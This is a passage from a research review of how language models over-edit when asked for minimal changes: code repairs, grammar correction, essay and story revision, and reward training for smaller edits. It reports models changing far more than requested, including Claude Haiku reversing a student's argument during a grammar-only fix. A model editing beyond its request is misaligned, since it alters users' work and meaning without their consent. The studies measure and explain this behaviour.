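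The average gap over the 16 pairings is about 0.05 on the rescaled range, which is smaller than readers may infer from the published figure of 14%. Zhong and colleagues write that the open models edit their own code "up to 14% less", and Vaughan (2026), in a blog post also titled *CROCODIL*, shortens this to a "14% cross-model edit tax". The figure comes from the largest single gap, between Qwen3.5's 0.24 on its own code and its 0.38 on Olmo 3 7B's. That is a difference of 0.14 on the rescaled range, which doesn't mean 14% more changed code.

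Over-editing depends far more on which model edits the code than on which model wrote it. Olmo 3 7B scored 0.60 on its own code, while none of the other four editors scored above 0.39 on code from any author. An unfamiliar style may add to over-editing, but it can't be the main cause if Olmo rewrites its own code almost as much as other authors' code.

#### Style or difficulty

The design partly guards against the possibility that another model's code might be harder to change. All the starting versions passed their tests, and because of the rescaling, a task that requires a large change from every model doesn't raise every model's score. The pass rates also count against this explanation in at least one case. GPT-OSS succeeded slightly more often on Olmo 3.1's code than on its own (67.6% against 64.5%), but its edits to Olmo 3.1's code were relatively larger (0.38 against 0.30).

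The comparison may also be skewed because a model's own code covers only functions it managed to write, which may be easier for it than the ones it failed to write. Comparing editors only on functions that all five models had written would remove this difference, but there may be few of them, since Olmo 3 7B contributed only 79 tasks. The scores also include edits that failed the tests, and there is no known minimal fix to compare the edits with. Some of the extra changes to other models' code may therefore be failed attempts at the task rather than over-editing.

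#### The pull towards a model's own style

In one example, Olmo 3 7B also renamed the variable `tmp_dir` to `td` while making a requested change to a function written by Qwen3.5. A plausible explanation, given in the whole-file argument, is that a model writing out code replaces wording to which it assigns low probability with wording it would have written itself. If so, a model would make smaller edits to its own code, because it already assigns that code high probability.

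Zhong and colleagues did not measure how probable the code was to each editor, so the mechanism is only inferred from edit sizes. Four of the models have public weights, so it could be tested directly. One could calculate the probability an editor gives each token of the original function and check whether the tokens it needlessly changes are the improbable ones.

#### Training on another model's code

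The researchers then trained Olmo 3 7B to make smaller edits, using 355 tasks in which Qwen3.5 had written the starting code. The reward multiplied a score for building and passing tests by a score for edit size:

size score = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.33 × model's edit size ÷ developer's edit size)

Edit size here is roughly the number of changed characters times the number of changed lines. An edit the same size as the developer's scores 0.75. An edit that changes twice as many characters and twice as many lines as the developer's is about four times as large and scores 0.43.

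Training shortened the average edit by over 40%, from 413 to 233 characters on Qwen3.5's code and from 291 to 166 on the model's own code. Much of that reduction came from edits that didn't work, since the model passed all the tests on only about a fifth of tasks even after training. It also returned about 20% of functions unchanged. On tasks it solved both before and after training, its edits shrank by 20% on Qwen3.5's code and 33% on GPT-OSS's, and grew by 2% on Olmo 3.1's.

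After training, the model also edited its own code much less, although it had been trained only on another model's code. It seems to have learned to edit less in general, so the result does little to show whether style had caused the large edits.

### Solutions the model may remember

A model might also rewrite a program because it has seen the problem in training and reproduces a solution it remembers. To test this, the researchers behind *Precise Debugging Benchmark* had Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.1-Codex rewrite the reference solutions so that they did the same thing in different words. They then inserted bugs as before, using either the model that had done the rewriting or a different one:

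| Starting program | Edit precision | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original solution | 73.0% | 76.2% |
| Rewritten, bugs by the same model | 76.5% | 76.4% |
| Rewritten, bugs by a different model | 75.8% | 74.8% |

Rewriting the original programs raised edit precision by about three points. The researchers conclude that memorization may have a marginal influence but doesn't account for the models' widespread rewriting. That seems right for one kind of memorization, in which a model pastes in the published solution from memory. The pasted solution would nearly match the original program but differ greatly from a rewritten one, so precision should have fallen sharply.

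The test does less to rule out other kinds of memory. The researchers describe rewriting the solutions but not the task descriptions, so a model could still recognize the problem and recall another solution to it. The rewriting also made a language model the code's author at the same time as it made the code less familiar. If models edit code less when it is closer to their own style, that could account for the three points. Bugs in programs written after a model's training data ended would be a cleaner test, since the model could not have seen the problem or its solution.

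### Correcting grammar

Minimal-edit grammar correction is a close equivalent of the minimal fix in code. The model should repair mistakes in grammar, spelling and punctuation and leave the rest of the sentence alone. Researchers compare its corrections with those of human annotators. Precision is the share of the model's corrections that the annotators also made, and recall is the share of the annotators' corrections that the model made.

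Recent models still change too much when given a plain request. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on essays by English learners and native speakers. When given a plain prompt to fix all grammar and spelling errors and copy any sentence that had none, the models often had a precision below 45%.

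An instruction to make only minimal edits helped most of the models, but it also made them miss more errors, lowering recall by 6 to 22 points. For example, the open model Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 45% to 56%, while its recall fell from 47% to 28%. On code, by contrast, the preservation instruction had slightly raised the average pass rate. This may be because a failing test shows that a program has a bug, while deciding whether a phrase is wrong or merely awkward often takes judgement.

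Gemini 3.1 Pro's precision on a benchmark's test set rose from about 53% to 82% when it received 15 sentences at a time and a much longer prompt refined for its model family. This matched the best single model trained for the task. So in prose, as in code, a large part of the unnecessary edits disappears when the prompt specifies what to leave alone.

#### How much of the surplus is chance

In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) had three small open models correct each text eight times. On web text with few errors, only 20% to 36% of the corrections in a single attempt matched the annotators'. Keeping only the corrections that appeared in all eight attempts raised this to between 38% and 42%.

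Some surplus corrections therefore arose by chance in a particular attempt, but most of the corrections a model made on every attempt still didn't match the annotators'. This suggests that over-correction is a consistent tendency, like the systematic additions Zhu and colleagues found in code.

Low precision can overstate the problem, because annotators miss errors. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025) found such errors while preparing data for *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*. They asked Llama 3.1 70B only to undo the artificial spacing in corrected sentences, but it made other changes in 6% to 8% of them. On one dataset, they judged that 81% of the sentences with these unrequested changes had needed the correction and that 13% of the changes were mistaken.

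#### Learning to change things from examples alone

Staruch and colleagues attribute over-correction to pretraining and instruction tuning, which they say make models inclined towards fluent text. They did not test that claim, but they did show that the mix of examples matters. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on three versions of the same collection. One contained only sentences with errors, another also contained the collection's correct sentences, and in the third they added still more correct sentences for the model to copy unchanged:

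| Share of sentences with errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60.7% | 58.8% |
| 65–69% | 69.0% | 57.1% |
| 40–41% | 71.4% | 53.4% |

Staruch and colleagues found that precision rose by more than ten points as the share of training sentences that needed a correction fell. Zhan and colleagues found something similar in code when they added correct programs to reinforcement learning, but their result could have come from the penalty on changed lines. Staruch and colleagues used no reward, so a model can learn to change too much simply because all its examples contain a change. Training a coding model only on programs that need repair could have the same effect.

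#### More text at once, fewer edits

Models also tend to edit a smaller share of sentences when they receive more text at once. Karpo and Chernodub kept the instructions the same and varied the number of sentences in each request. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34% of sentences untouched when given one at a time and 51% when given 120 at a time. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 44% to 81%. They suspect that the model has less attention for each sentence in a longer request, but they did not measure attention.

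If the same thing happened in code, it could help explain why models rewrite short functions more than code in large repositories. However, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports lower edit precision on longer programs, which suggests the opposite. Bugs in longer programs may also be harder to locate, so settling the question would require a test that adds irrelevant code to the same repair task.

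### Revising essays and stories

Models also alter style and meaning when asked for small corrections to longer texts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku on the first drafts of 86 essays that students had written and then revised in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Even when told to make only necessary corrections, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. When the students revised their own drafts, the share of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

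In one case, a student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh their drawbacks. Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The equivalent in code is contract drift, where a repair changes what a function returns.

The prompts included an expert's advice on improving each essay, which conflicts with a request for minimal edits and might explain some of the changes. It probably doesn't explain all of them, because the students had the same advice, and the models shifted even further towards emotional language without it.

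van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, studied broader requests. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each revised 300 personal stories, with a prompt to "improve" or merely "rewrite" them. All three models moved all 13 measures of style in the same direction, towards longer words, more commas and fewer contractions. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by 32%.

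These changes are evidence that models tend towards a common style, though they aren't over-editing, because the requests invited a rewrite. The rewritten stories were also easier for GPT-2, an older language model, to predict, as expected if models replace unusual wording with more likely wording. Gemini's results fit that explanation less well, because it changed the stories' style the most but its versions gained the least in predictability.

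The ranking of the three models is more informative. GPT-5.4 changed the stories least and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed them most, whatever the prompt. On short functions, GPT-5.4 had by far the largest excess edit distance. If a single general tendency to rewrite explained both results, the models should have ranked similarly on both tasks. The difference suggests that something specific to code adds to GPT-5.4's edits, and a reward for passing tests is one candidate. But the two tasks differ in so many ways that this is only weak evidence.

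### What over-correction in prose implies about rewards

Models may learn to over-edit from rewards on code and then do the same with prose. Ke and colleagues saw broad editing spread from Python to Verilog, so it could conceivably spread to English too. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Karpo and Chernodub cite two studies from 2023 that had already found over-correction in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, before test-passing rewards were in wide use. Over-editing therefore probably doesn't require rewards for passing tests, though such rewards may well make it worse in code.

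Studies of prose editing don't help much in determining whether models rewrite too much because of their training data or because of raters' preferences. The chat models in these studies had typically been through both instruction tuning and preference training, and either could lead a model to produce polished text. The Gemma 2 experiment shows that examples can shift the habit, but Google had already tuned that model before the experiment.

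### Treating a repair as a request for robust code

Zhu and colleagues favour the explanation that over-editing is "a task-framing mismatch", in which the model behaves as if it had been asked for robust code when the task was to recover the original. This is consistent with the defensive checks in most of the very large edits and with the improvement when the prompt mentions preserving the code.

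Task framing is compatible with the three training causes. Polished example answers, raters who choose the sturdier of two repairs and hidden tests that reward extra checks could each teach a model to read requests this way. Like sycophancy, task framing is a label for a pattern of behaviour whose origin still needs explaining.

The word "complete" in the request may have invited additions to the code, in which case the models were reading the request correctly. But ambiguous wording can't explain why Llama 3.1 70B corrected grammar when its task was only to fix spacing, or why the essay revisions went far beyond necessary corrections.

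Some surplus edits don't look like attempts at robustness. Renaming `tmp_dir` to `td` doesn't make a program safer, and neither does solving the task again in a different way, which Zhu and colleagues found almost as often as defensive checks. The model's tendency to write in its own style explains the renaming better.

To test whether models misread the request, researchers could show a model its own large repair alongside the minimal fix and ask which one better matches what the user asked for. A model that picks the large repair has probably misunderstood the task. If it picks the minimal fix but still writes large repairs, it can recognize what the user wanted, and the cause must lie in how it writes code.
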